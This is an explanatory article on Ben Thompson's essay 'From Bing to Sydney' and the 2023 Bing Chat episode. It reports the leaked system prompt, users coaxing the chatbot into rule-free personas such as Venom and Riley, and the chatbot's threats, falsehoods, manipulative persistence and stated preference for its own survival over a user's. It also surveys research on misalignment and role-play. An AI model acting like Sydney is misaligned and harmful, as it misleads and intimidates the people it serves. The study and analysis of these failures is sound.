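# Ben Thompson's "From Bing to Sydney": personality, not search, as the product

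## Bing Chat and Sydney, February 2023

The technology analyst Ben Thompson published the essay "From Bing to Sydney" in February 2023 in Stratechery, a newsletter on the business of technology. It is about Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had added to its search engine on 7 February, and especially Sydney, its emotional and sometimes hostile persona. A persona is a consistent character, with a tone and apparent wishes, that a language model keeps up in conversation. After talking with Sydney for two hours, Thompson concluded that the persona mattered rather than the search engine. He claims that people will want a computer with a personality more than one with correct facts. He also claims that aligning a language model, or getting it to behave as its developers intend, may mean choosing the right persona. Thompson wrote during the episode, before Microsoft had said which model was behind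 Bing Chat and before much was known about the decision to release it.

### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a vast amount of writing, much of it from the web. This training produces a base model, which only continues text. It may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or the kind of abuse that follows questions on some internet forums.

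Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant gives polite and useful replies. In a further step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences and use its scores to train the chatbot to give answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI, which supplied Microsoft's model, had used both steps on ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. About two months later, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users.

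The operator of a chatbot also writes a system prompt, hidden instructions placed before the user's first message on matters such as what name the model should use or which subjects it should avoid. The model keeps no memory between messages, so at every turn the software feeds it the whole text again, from the system prompt to the newest message, and the model continues from there. In a long conversation, much of that text is therefore the chatbot's own earlier replies.

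Bing Chat also ran live web searches and added material from the results to the model's input before the model wrote its reply. Windows Central's *GPT-4 was just announced* describes how it combined the model with data from Bing so that answers could draw on current information. A chatbot working only from its training data has no information about last week's news. But adding search results meant that text nobody at Microsoft had chosen, including news stories and tweets about Bing Chat itself, could enter the input in the middle of a conversation.

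### The tests in India

The name Sydney was older than Bing Chat. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston described it as an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. In the Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) quotes that statement and a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out.

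Gupta said the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta brup reporting it, the chatbot replied that this was useless: "No one will listen to you or believe you." It also called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor reported that the customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it was a Bing issue.

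Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. The date of the post is evidence that they were, because in November 2022 there was no public example of Sydney to imitate, and the replies closely resemble those that users in the United States began to publish three months later.

### The launch and the leak

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list the same day. It called the model behind the chatbot Prometheus. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, described it as a next-generation model but declined to say whether it was GPT-4, OpenAI's then-unreleased successor to the model behind ChatGPT.

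Microsoft gave safety a prominent place at the launch event. The next day, Fortune (2023) described a keynote presentation by an executive in charge of responsible AI and a separate session with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the panel. The executives spoke at length about layers of oversight and safeguards "without providing all that much detail". Microsoft had reason to dwell on safety because in 2016 it had withdrawn its chatbot Tay less than a day after putting it on Twitter, after Tay began posting racist and sexist messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in February 2023 that the company had needed to solve the problems behind Tay to avoid repeating the mistake.

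The system prompt leaked on 8 February. It identified the model as the chat mode of Bing, called it Sydney throughout, and instructed it not to disclose that name. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the text was genuine. By then, users were asking for Sydney and for its opinion of the rules.

### The Avatar, von Hagen and Roose exchanges

One of the best-known conversations began when a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The blogger thezvi reproduces the user's summary in *AI #1*, a long roundup of the episode. The film had opened in December 2022, but the chatbot maintained that the year was still 2022. When the user disagreed, it suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and it ended by saying, "You have not been a good user." The user had asked an ordinary question, so this exchange is better evidence of a fault in the product than the many in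 which users set out to provoke a quarrel.

Marvin von Hagen's case depended on the search function. He had posted the leaked rules on Twitter on 9 February, and five days later he asked Bing Chat what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet, and described him as a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", adding, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Reporters had similar experiences. In a long conversation with the Associated Press, the chatbot complained about earlier coverage of its mistakes, compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

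Bing Chat had no means of carrying out these threats, and some of them disappeared from the screen. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded a video in which the chatbot threatened him, and then a stock apology replaced the message. The most likely explanation is that a separate filter checked the text only after the model had begun to display it.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had the conversation with Sydney that reached the widest public. It lasted two hours, and the newspaper ran the story on its front page and published the transcript. A chronology in *Notes from Bing Chat*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), dates Roose's article to 16 February, nine days after the launch. Thompson also spent two hours talking with Sydney around that time.

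Roose opened with questions about the chatbot's name and rules, then asked what its "shadow self" would be like, using Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that a person hides. The chatbot said it would want to be human and listed destructive acts that might satisfy it, including hacking into other websites and spreading misinformation. The first version of the list vanished from the screen, and Roose got a second by asking hypothetically. When he pressed for the names of employees on the project, the chatbot gave Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, which thezvi took to be invented. Roose later asked for a secret it had never told anyone. After some delay, it replied that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

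Some of this was Roose's doing, since he brought up the shadow self. thezvi judged the chatbot's answer a very good response to the prompt; a system that predicts text will produce text about feelings when asked how it feels, and the result should not be taken too seriously. This explains the first hour of the conversation better than the second. When Roose said that he was married, the chatbot answered that he was not happily married and kept returning to the subject until he ended the conversation. He had asked for a secret, but not for this persistence, and Microsoft plainly had not meant to release a search engine that would not drop the subject of a user's marriage.

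### Five turns a session

On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to five turns (a user message and a reply) and each user to fifty turns a day. It also stopped the chatbot from talking about itself. The chatbot now answered questions about its feelings or about Sydney with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". Microsoft also revised the system prompt to instruct the model to end any conversation in which it disagreed with the user.

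In a post that Mollman quotes, Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice-president for search and AI, attributed the problem to very long sessions, which he said could "confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". The five-turn limit follows from that explanation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that suggesting the failures were just a matter of tone was disingenuous. The *Avatar* quarrel supports his point, because Bing's first error in it was factual.

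Many users were furious and called the restricted version useless. Some wrote that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney, and a few of them believed it had been sentient. thezvi thought the ban on self-reference should not take away anything useful, but that anyone using Bing for real research would now lose the context of their conversation after five messages and have to start over. The daily cap might have been meant as much to save money as to improve safety.

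Microsoft gradually raised the limits to 30 turns a session and 300 a day, and later renamed the product Copilot. Some users kept finding ways to bring Sydney back. In August 2024, Microsoft removed the "Creative" mode, which had still given them access to the model behind the persona.

Microsoft's executives defended the release by arguing that only the public could have found the problem. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a similar remark that Yusuf Mehdi, the vice-president in charge of consumer marketing, made to the news site Axios that month: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." The complaint from India weakens this defence considerably. Microsoft had already taken the chatbot out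 of the lab, a user had met the hostile persona, and a description of it had been on the company's own forum for eleven weeks before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who ran Microsoft's web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

### What came out later

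OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing had been running on it, as many had assumed, GeekWire reported. Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". Bing Chat had launched five weeks earlier, on 7 February, so it had used GPT-4 from the first day, and much of the public had first encountered the model as Sydney.

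In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft before the launch. In the newspaper's words, as quoted by HKCERT, OpenAI warned of "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI’s technology without training it more", and it suggested that Microsoft move more slowly. Microsoft went ahead anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* reasonably called the warning prescient.

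The Indian tests came up again a year later, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance division in April 2024, described them to the New York Times. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said the board learned of the tests through reports of strange behaviour but did nothing to stop the wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

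OpenAI's board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey reconstructed the affair in a book, which the newspaper excerpted in March 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, lists among the directors' grievances that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval and that Altman had not told them. He had also told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Business Today (2025), writing about the book, gives the directors' reasons as perceived deception, poor corporate governance and concern over safety.

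Hagey's account and Shaw's denial cannot both be right about the model. Kokotajlo's knowledge was second-hand, but Hagey drew on insiders. Microsoft has also said OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, in time for tests that autumn. Roulston's statement about "earlier models" describes what Microsoft began testing in 2020 and does not cover what was running in India two years later. The replies Gupta posted also repeat one sentence with small variations, a pattern thezvi noticed in Roose's transcript. On balance the evidence favours Hagey's version, in which an early GPT-4 was talking to people in India before ChatGPT existed.

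## What Thompson saw and what he argued

Ben Thompson writes about the strategy of technology companies in his newsletter, Stratechery. Before he began making his living from it in 2014, he had worked at Apple, at Microsoft on Windows apps, and at Automattic, which develops WordPress. He is best known for aggregation theory, his account of how companies such as Google and Facebook dominate their markets by owning the direct relationship with users while each additional user costs them almost nothing. He wrote about Sydney as an analyst of what people will use and who profits from it, and had no particular authority on how language models work.

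"From Bing to Sydney" dates from 15 February 2023, the day before Kevin Roose's article in the New York Times. Thompson quotes tweets posted on the 14th, and Axios had described his conversations with Sydney by the 16th. He first published the essay as an Update, a post for paying subscribers, but soon opened it to everyone. Stratechery still lists it among its pieces on the implications of AI.

### A week of writing about Bing

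Stratechery (2023) lists four earlier Updates that month on the new Bing and Google's attempts to answer it. The first, *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, came out on 8 February, the day after the launch, and treated Bing Chat as a search product. Thompson thought its biggest advantage over ChatGPT was its access to the current web, which let it answer a question about the basketball record LeBron James had set the night before. It also gave a decent summary of Thompson's own opinion on whether there was a recession, though in another test it made up a paragraph he had never written. In a remark that points towards the later essay, Thompson found it "a bit less magical than ChatGPT" that Bing displayed the searches it was running while the user waited.

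Thompson used his short time with Scott and Altman to ask about the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. He said new products usually need close integration inside one company, but here one company built the model and another built the product. Altman answered that he had once imagined training a model and then handing it over to Microsoft, but in practice the two companies worked together at each step, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's early input on how the model should behave. A week later, Thompson asked whether the companies had done a poor job of keeping Sydney at bay, or whether Sydney was "simply too strong".

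In his Update of 14 February, Thompson asked why nobody had caught several errors in Microsoft's demonstration of the new Bing. In that context, the *Avatar* quarrel was notable as another factual error by Bing. But he closed by doubting that users would mind very much. People are often wrong, he wrote, yet we like talking to them and learning from them, so a computer that seemed human might need only "good enough accuracy" to catch on. The next day's essay dropped the focus on errors but kept this closing idea.

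### Two hours with Sydney

Thompson had been trying to reproduce the strange exchanges that other users had published, but copying their prompts never worked. He finally made progress by asking about Marvin von Hagen, whom Bing Chat had just called a threat. The chatbot gave a harmless description of him as a student in Munich and a member of a tunnelling team who had recently tweeted about its rules. Its next four answers were just as mild. It said it did not mind the tweets, saw no sign that von Hagen meant harm, would report any harm to its developers, and had neither the desire nor the ability to take revenge.

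Thompson then asked it to play a Sydney without rules. He reports that this time it wrote several paragraphs about ways of taking revenge on von Hagen, but that a stock refusal replaced them before he could take a screenshot, so his description is the only record of the answer.

He spent the rest of the session trying to get it back, with compliments, appeals to research and finally reproaches. The chatbot kept refusing, usually ending its replies with a smiling emoji. It said it had erased the answer for breaking its rules, but this was probably a guess, since a separate filter seems to have removed the text. Thompson then told it that a new rule barred it from disagreeing with him. It rejected that too, writing "I have the right to disagree with your statements," as long as it did so respectfully and with evidence. He also asked why it was a bad assistant, and it replied by asking why he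 was a bad researcher.

In a new session, Thompson tried sympathy and got Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite in every way. Sydney suggested that this AI might teach Kevin Liu, the student who had first revealed the name Sydney, a lesson by giving him false information, insulting him or hacking him back. It called the character Venom. When Thompson pressed for more, Sydney supplied things Venom might say, such as that Liu was a bad hacker with no friends and no future, and added that saying them would not be nice. It also recounted a conversation between itself and Venom, with a smiling emoji after each of its own sentences and a devil emoji after each of Venom's. That text disappeared too, after about fifty lines, but by then Thompson was recording his screen.

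Sydney named several more opposites, including Fury, who would not have been very nice to Liu either. It also told Thompson it sometimes liked to go by Riley. He talked at length with Riley, who said Sydney felt constrained by the rules and Riley had much more freedom.

All this took about two hours. In the last exchange before he began to write, Thompson referred to Sydney as a girl. It became extremely upset, and when he refused to apologise, it ended the conversation. It told him that he was not a good person and that it would block him, report him to its developers and forget him. It did forget him, because no session carried over into the next. Thompson was delighted by what he called "an incredible experience", and he classed Sydney's judgement of his character as more chatbot misinformation.

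### Personality over search

Like others, Thompson had been judging Bing Chat in his reporting by whether its answers were right. He now thought this focus on facts missed the point. Sydney had gripped him for two hours, and he had wanted to understand how it worked and, as he put it, "how she felt", rather than learn anything about the world.

He saw the same preference in the public. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users within weeks despite its mistakes, and Thompson took what people chose as better evidence than what they said they wanted. In the previous day's Update, he had concluded that the breakthrough AI product so far was "not substance but style". Although ChatGPT had no web search, it is an awkward example for him because it was polite and rather bland, without much personality. Its users may have come for help with essays and computer code, where a fluent draft is useful even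 if it needs some correcting.

Search also got in Thompson's way while he was talking to Sydney. A search result felt to him like an actor stepping out of a part, and it often brought back the ordinary Bing. The model receives the earlier conversation at each turn, and it seemed to him to give most weight to its latest answer, so an answer that followed a search result was likely to be in the same neutral style. He compared the experience to *Hades*, a video game in which players start again each time they die but keep some of what they have collected. Whenever he got stuck, he too had to start again and coax Sydney out from behind Bing's rules.

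This explanation fits how a language model continues a text, but it holds only for some searches. Bing Chat had threatened von Hagen after a search found his tweet about its rules, so results about Sydney could evidently trigger the persona. Thompson's first session began with a question about von Hagen.

The quarrel that ended his last session led Thompson to conclude that Sydney was "incredibly ill-suited to being a search engine". Microsoft and Google would not want a search engine that told customers they were bad people, and Thompson did not want to lose Sydney by accidentally triggering a search. In his account, the search engine and the personality were two products that interfered with each other, and he preferred the personality, which Microsoft had not meant to release.

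### Lemoine, LaMDA and the value of making things up

Thompson then turned to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had said in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. After Lemoine contacted members of the government and hired a lawyer to represent the model, Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later fired him. Lemoine had also published a conversation with LaMDA, and Thompson reprinted three passages from it. In them, LaMDA interprets a Zen saying about a broken mirror, explains why it describes experiences it cannot have had, and reports a feeling of "falling forward into an unknown future that holds great danger".

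Thompson wrote that he now felt a bit of empathy for Lemoine. He said he did not think Sydney was sentient, but he felt that he had "crossed the Rubicon" for reasons he found hard to explain. Unlike Lemoine's claim about the machine itself, Thompson's claim was about the effect a machine could have on the person talking to it, which does not depend on whether the machine feels anything.

The second passage led Thompson to a new view of hallucination, in which language models make things up and present them as fact. Lemoine had asked LaMDA why it talked about things it had never done, such as being in a classroom, and it answered that it was trying to empathise. Thompson argued that an invented answer is a bad one for a search engine, but that inventing is also a way of creating, and that LaMDA had created something to make a person feel something.

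He was relying on LaMDA's own account of what it was doing. John Wentworth, in a comment about Sydney that thezvi quotes, warns that the literal content of a model's output need not have anything to do with what is going on inside the model. LaMDA's talk of empathy could therefore be one more invention. The general point holds even if it is, because readers enjoy novels without believing them. But they know that they are reading a novel. The Associated Press reporter whom Bing Chat tied to a murder had not asked for fiction, and the stories about Venom involved a real student.

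Thompson expected large companies to back away from chatbots like Sydney. He thought Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, who ran Microsoft and Google, might worry about losing their jobs as Lemoine had. Some other company would then find a way to sell "Sydney unleashed", the product Thompson wanted. His model for it was Samantha, the computer companion in the film *Her*, though he was not sure people were ready for it.

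Nadella had presented the new Bing as the start of a race with Google, but Thompson ended his argument by doubting that these models threatened Google at all. He saw them instead as the next step after social media. Facebook showed people content from their own network, TikTok showed them content from across the whole service, and a chatbot would make content for each person. This part of the essay is closest to his usual work because it is about who will hold the user's attention.

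Thompson was much more tentative about the essay's other main claim, which concerned alignment. It came from the pseudonymous writer janus, who suggested that a model settles into one of several characters found in its training text, so aligning it might mean selecting the right one. Thompson said he did not know whether this was true.

### How much one evening can show

Thompson's claim about what people want rests on his own experience in the first days of a new technology, and he has a professional interest in technology. His annoyance at search results is weak evidence about search, because he wasn't trying to look anything up. Anyone who wanted a film's showtimes would have been annoyed by the personality instead, as the user in the *Avatar* quarrel presumably was.

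Thompson's prompts also helped shape the character he described. An article in the AI Incident Database compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept a partner's premise and build on it. The article is about Roose's conversation, but the comparison fits Thompson's at least as well. Bing Chat gave five calm answers before he asked it to pretend, and it produced Venom because he asked for an opposite. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) quotes a similar explanation from Microsoft, that the model at times tried to reflect the tone of the questions. The transcripts show small signs of this. Thompson says that Bing rejected even the word "assistant", and its hidden rules did tell it to identify as Bing Search instead. Yet when he called it a helpful assistant, it called itself one in its next answer, and its question about the bad researcher was his own question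 reversed.

Imitation does not explain everything, because an improviser goes along with a partner's suggestions and Sydney kept refusing. It would not repeat the erased answer or accept the rule against disagreeing. Part of this was recitation, since it described its rules as "confidential and permanent" three times in almost the same words. The last quarrel is harder to explain, because Thompson provoked it but had not asked for a character who would tell him he was not "a nice and respectful user". The person who asked about *Avatar* had received much the same reproach after an ordinary question. Two people with different purposes had met the same character, which is good evidence that Thompson had not simply invented it.

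James Vincent made the main objection at the time on 17 February, in The Verge's *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*. An animal fails the mirror test if it takes its reflection for another animal. Vincent thought Thompson and Roose were failing a version of it, because a chatbot reflects the human writing in its training data and follows the user's lead. He wrote that they denied Sydney was sentient but wanted to believe. He pointed to Thompson's use of female pronouns for Sydney and his description of the experience as "mind-blowing", and warned that such language gives software unearned authority over people's emotions as well as over facts.

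This is a fair complaint about the way Thompson wrote, but it weakens his claim about what people want much less, and some of Vincent's examples support that claim. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with a few stock phrases, captivated its users and alarmed its designer. The week the essay appeared, users of the companion app Replika were mourning because the company had removed its erotic and romantic role-play. Vincent admitted that he had felt much as Thompson and Roose did when he talked to Bing himself. If people form attachments this easily, even to simple programs, a company can probably sell them a program to become attached to.

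The disagreement is over whether anyone should offer personality as a product. The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Willison (2023) quoted on 16 February, called it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had feelings. A philosophy professor writing in Fortune (2023) a month later thought the pressing question was why people so readily imagine that machines are sentient. Both saw a danger in people's tendency to attribute feelings to machines. Thompson saw a market in it, and said little about the danger beyond doubting that people were ready.

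Thompson could fairly infer from one evening with Sydney that text on a screen can hold the attention of a busy, well-informed adult for two hours, that accuracy had nothing to do with it, and that the persona and the search engine worked badly together. He could not tell how many people would feel the same, whether they would come back once the novelty wore off, or whether they would give up correct answers for that experience.

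### Reception in February 2023

In Marginal Revolution's *From Bing to Sydney*, the economist Tyler Cowen called Thompson's essay difficult to summarise and told readers they should definitely read it. His excerpt leaves out almost all of the dialogue and keeps Thompson's argument about why facts miss the point and why search was an irritant. Cowen added one comparison, to the Romantic idea of the "daemon", which he thought had now come to life. He did not say whether he expected others to share Thompson's taste.

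John Gruber, Thompson's friend and co-host on the podcast *Dithering*, was more interested in the transcripts. His Daring Fireball post *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* reproduces the dispute over the new rule at length and calls the exchanges as captivating as good science fiction. Gruber was not convinced that Microsoft had released the product too soon, because the company had clearly marked it as a test version and he saw no sign that the product had harmed anyone. He also quoted Roose, who had independently stopped thinking that factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. Roose drew a darker conclusion than Thompson and worried that the models would learn to persuade people to do harmful things.

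News sites mostly repeated the strangest parts, and not always accurately. Axios wrote that Thompson had got Bing to "vow revenge" on von Hagen, although the chatbot had denied wanting revenge until he asked it to pretend. Futurism wrote that he questioned Venom directly, but it was Sydney who described what Venom might say. Futurism did take up half of his argument, concluding that the technology's real use was to entertain and that it would not soon replace a search engine for anything important. It saw this as a limitation, whereas Thompson saw a business opportunity. Futurism, Gruber and Cowen did not discuss his prediction that the real rival was social media.

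The blogger thezvi liked the comparison with *Hades* and titled a section "Sydney the Game", but wanted the opposite of what Thompson wanted. Hallucinations, thezvi expected, would bother users more than a chatbot that sometimes developed an attitude, because users could restart a chat but would have to check every answer for errors. The post cited a test in which 7 of Bing's 15 answers about major news stories contained inaccurate information. Thompson was reporting a preference after using Bing Chat, while thezvi had not yet been able to try it and was predicting one.

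## Why Sydney happened and what it showed about AI risk

Microsoft blamed very long sessions for Sydney's behaviour, but that didn't explain why a long session would make a chatbot hostile rather than just confused. Outsiders soon had two main explanations, one about how Microsoft had trained the model and the other about the characters in the text it had learned from.

### A model trained in a hurry

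Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed in February 2023 that Prometheus was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had fine-tuned on sample dialogues and released without RLHF. Microsoft had been building chatbots since the early 2010s, and Gwern suggested that it had added OpenAI's model to that older work, perhaps also using its collections of chatbot conversations, in which people like to bicker. Live search results then added unfamiliar text during a chat.

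Sample dialogues train a model by imitation. They usually show an assistant behaving well in a conversation that has gone well so far, and seldom show one recovering after insulting somebody. The software feeds the chatbot's own replies back to it at every turn, so one bad reply puts the model in a conversation unlike its examples and makes the next reply more likely to be bad too. Robots trained by imitation have the same problem. A car that has copied only good driving has no example to follow once it drifts towards the edge of the road. RLHF reduces the problem because people rate the model's own replies, including the bad ones. Gwern's theory therefore predicts a chatbot that starts politely and gets worse, as Bing Chat did with both Thompson and Roose.

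The evidence for it was circumstantial. Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft, had described the safety training at the launch, and Gwern found nothing in her description that resembled RLHF. Mikhail Parakhin tweeted on 1 March that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which Gwern took as a sign that RLHF had only just arrived. OpenAI's warning before the launch supported the same conclusion. OpenAI staff also gave the Atlantic a description of GPT-4, as it first came out of training, that sounds much like Sydney. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, said it tended "to be a bit of a mirror", and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said it could suggest "crazy, manipulative things" to a user who wanted a date.

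Parakhin had a narrower explanation. In long conversations, he wrote, a fault in the tagging left the model "confused who said what", so it continued the existing pattern, and an argument is most likely to continue as an argument. A user who was rude for several turns could get the model to predict the user's next line instead of the chatbot's reply. His team had missed this because most conversations lasted only one to three turns. The fault would explain Sydney's habit of turning criticism back on the user, as when it asked Thompson why he was a bad researcher. It explains less well the *Avatar* quarrel and the threat to Marvin von Hagen, which both began with ordinary questions.

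In December 2023 Charles Duhigg contradicted Gwern, reporting in the New Yorker that Microsoft had used RLHF, which he mentioned by name. He drew largely on Microsoft sources. A tester had asked GPT-4 to play a sexual predator talking to a twelve-year-old, and it had done so alarmingly well. Bird ordered new safeguards, and hundreds of workers then compared pairs of answers to train the model. Gwern suspected that the article had mixed up work done before and after the launch, though Microsoft might also have done its RLHF so badly that nobody noticed.

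Parakhin's tweet of 1 March fits the first possibility. But Gwern also treated the Wall Street Journal's report of OpenAI's warning as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. That goes too far, because the Journal reported only that the model needed more training. Prometheus very probably had too little RLHF in February 2023, but it is still uncertain whether it had none.

### A character from the training text

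Thompson found the other explanation in a Twitter thread that janus had posted the day before his essay. janus asked why the model had converged on this character instead of ChatGPT's, and guessed that a highly intelligent model is incoherent as a subordinate, so the text it produces treats users as equals at best. More broadly, janus called language models "archetype-attractors". janus pictured the character types in human writing as separate basins, like hollows a ball can roll into, and thought the ability to choose the basin might be very important. Thompson based his tentative claim about alignment on this idea.

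In Stratechery, Thompson wrote that he thought the model had found a character who was "under-appreciated and over-achieving" and constantly felt disrespected. Sydney had told him it was OpenAI's partner, not its puppet, whereas the ordinary Bing would say only that it was a chat mode of the search engine.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed janus's idea more carefully in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using Bing Chat as one of their examples. The hidden prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text with what that character would plausibly say. The description is necessarily short. As the conversation grows, it adds to the character and can overwrite it, so a user may change the character without meaning to. The possible characters come from the training text. A declaration of love to a married man sets up a love triangle, and fiction is full of rejected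 lovers. Machines that turn on people to protect themselves when attacked are also familiar from fiction.

They then qualify the comparison with an actor, because an actor has studied one part in advance, and offer the game of twenty questions as a closer analogy. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without ever settling on an object. If the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different one. Similarly, the model keeps a range of possible characters open, and the conversation narrows that range. On this account, there was no real Sydney hidden behind Bing's rules for Thompson to uncover, and Sydney was a role just as Riley and Venom were.

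A blog post from that month, *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), gives an example. A user named Thomas Rice gave Bing Chat the same encoded message several times. It translated the message differently each time and sometimes claimed to have used a website to do it. In the last translation, the message was addressed to Sydney, a detail that suits a story about a secret message. According to the post, the prompt describes a better chatbot than the model can be, so the model makes things up to stay in character.

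*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots affirm what their users say, finds a similar process in Roose's transcript. Bing described itself as software until Roose had asked several questions that assumed it had emotions. Its language then became emotional and repetitive, almost childlike, and each side's wording began to reinforce the other's.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and said it was unclear how well their account held after reinforcement learning, which might blur the distinction between the model and the character it plays. If Prometheus had little RLHF, their account fits Sydney better than it fits most later chatbots.

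The training and persona explanations are compatible. Poor training explains why the polite assistant did not last, and the persona account explains why a recognisable character replaced it instead of nonsense. Gwern used both, suggesting that the name Sydney might prompt the model towards a young, passive-aggressive woman out of *Mean Girls*. RLHF is also one way of selecting a persona. When Shanahan and colleagues asked the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT about its use of "I" in May 2023, its reply described the word as a linguistic convention and no sign of self-awareness. That model was closely related to the one behind Sydney, so janus's guess that intelligence rules out a modest character was probably wrong.

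If bad training was the only cause of Sydney's behavior, better training should fix it. But if a model learns many characters from its text, training may only make one of them the default, and users could still bring out the others.

### The dispute over what Sydney showed

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, collected screenshots of the worst conversations in a post called *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. In one, the chatbot told a user, "I don't care if you are dead or alive". Hubinger could not be certain every example was real, but they shared faults and repetitions that he thought would be hard to fake. He was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed, and thought the failures were worse than anything he had seen from ChatGPT. He worried that Bing Chat might be running on a larger model, and that such failures might be harder to remove as models grew.

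He pointed to a study he had done with Ethan Perez and others, which asked models large numbers of written questions. Before any RLHF, the largest models gave answers favouring their own survival about 60% of the time, while smaller ones stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. The study also found that some forms of RLHF made such answers more common. This is weak evidence for the worry, and Sydney added little to it. If Microsoft had mostly skipped RLHF, Sydney could not show that RLHF fails on large models. OpenAI also got a much better-behaved assistant out of GPT-4 within weeks.

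Other critics objected that a printed threat is not evidence of intent. John Wentworth had made the same argument about Sydney's messages in general. The chatbot told von Hagen that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues quote this and answer that there is "no-one at home". They argue that people in stories and on the internet want to live, so a model that continues human dialogue will produce characters who want to live too.

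However, they do not find this very reassuring. A system playing a character bent on survival can do as much harm as a person who means it, if it can act. Someone who has sent money to a fraudster is no better off for learning that the fraudster was only a character. Bing Chat's threats came to nothing only because the product lacked the tools to carry them out.

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether Bing Chat's behavior was a first sign of the dangers he had been writing about, and answered "yes and no." He had no access to Bing Chat and relied on tweets and articles. He was concerned about systems that develop their own goals through ambitious trial-and-error training, and he doubted that Bing Chat's training left much room for that. He thought it was more likely acting out a kind of story it had seen before. He also accepted Gwern's guess that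 it had received less of the training that makes a chatbot polite, which might be simple to fix. He saw no risk of a global catastrophe from Bing Chat itself.

Karnofsky's "yes" was about the companies, which were racing to build more powerful systems with very little idea of what went on inside them. Nobody could say for certain why Bing Chat behaved as it did. Karnofsky expected it to become less strange, and warned that this might be falsely reassuring. This seems the soundest reading of the episode because, whichever explanation of Sydney is right, Microsoft had released a model whose behaviour surprised its own engineers.

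Gwern doubted that such an episode could persuade anyone who was not already worried. People who think the danger of AI is speculative often say they will take it seriously after a "warning shot", a small failure that comes before a large one. Gwern called this circular. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, anyone unconvinced can call the warning shot a minor bug that the company has already patched. Yet the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody and still turned much of the public against nuclear power.

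The way people used Sydney in political debate about AI fits Gwern's view fairly well. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited Roose's conversation when he called for stronger regulation before the US Senate in July 2023. Both had already been warning about advanced AI for years, and Sydney gave them an example that an audience could understand immediately.

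### Sydney in later models

In February 2023, Gwern wrote that "'Sydney' is now immortal" because articles, tweets and screenshots had put the persona on the web. A chatbot with search could find it immediately, and Gwern predicted that any model later trained on web text would learn it.

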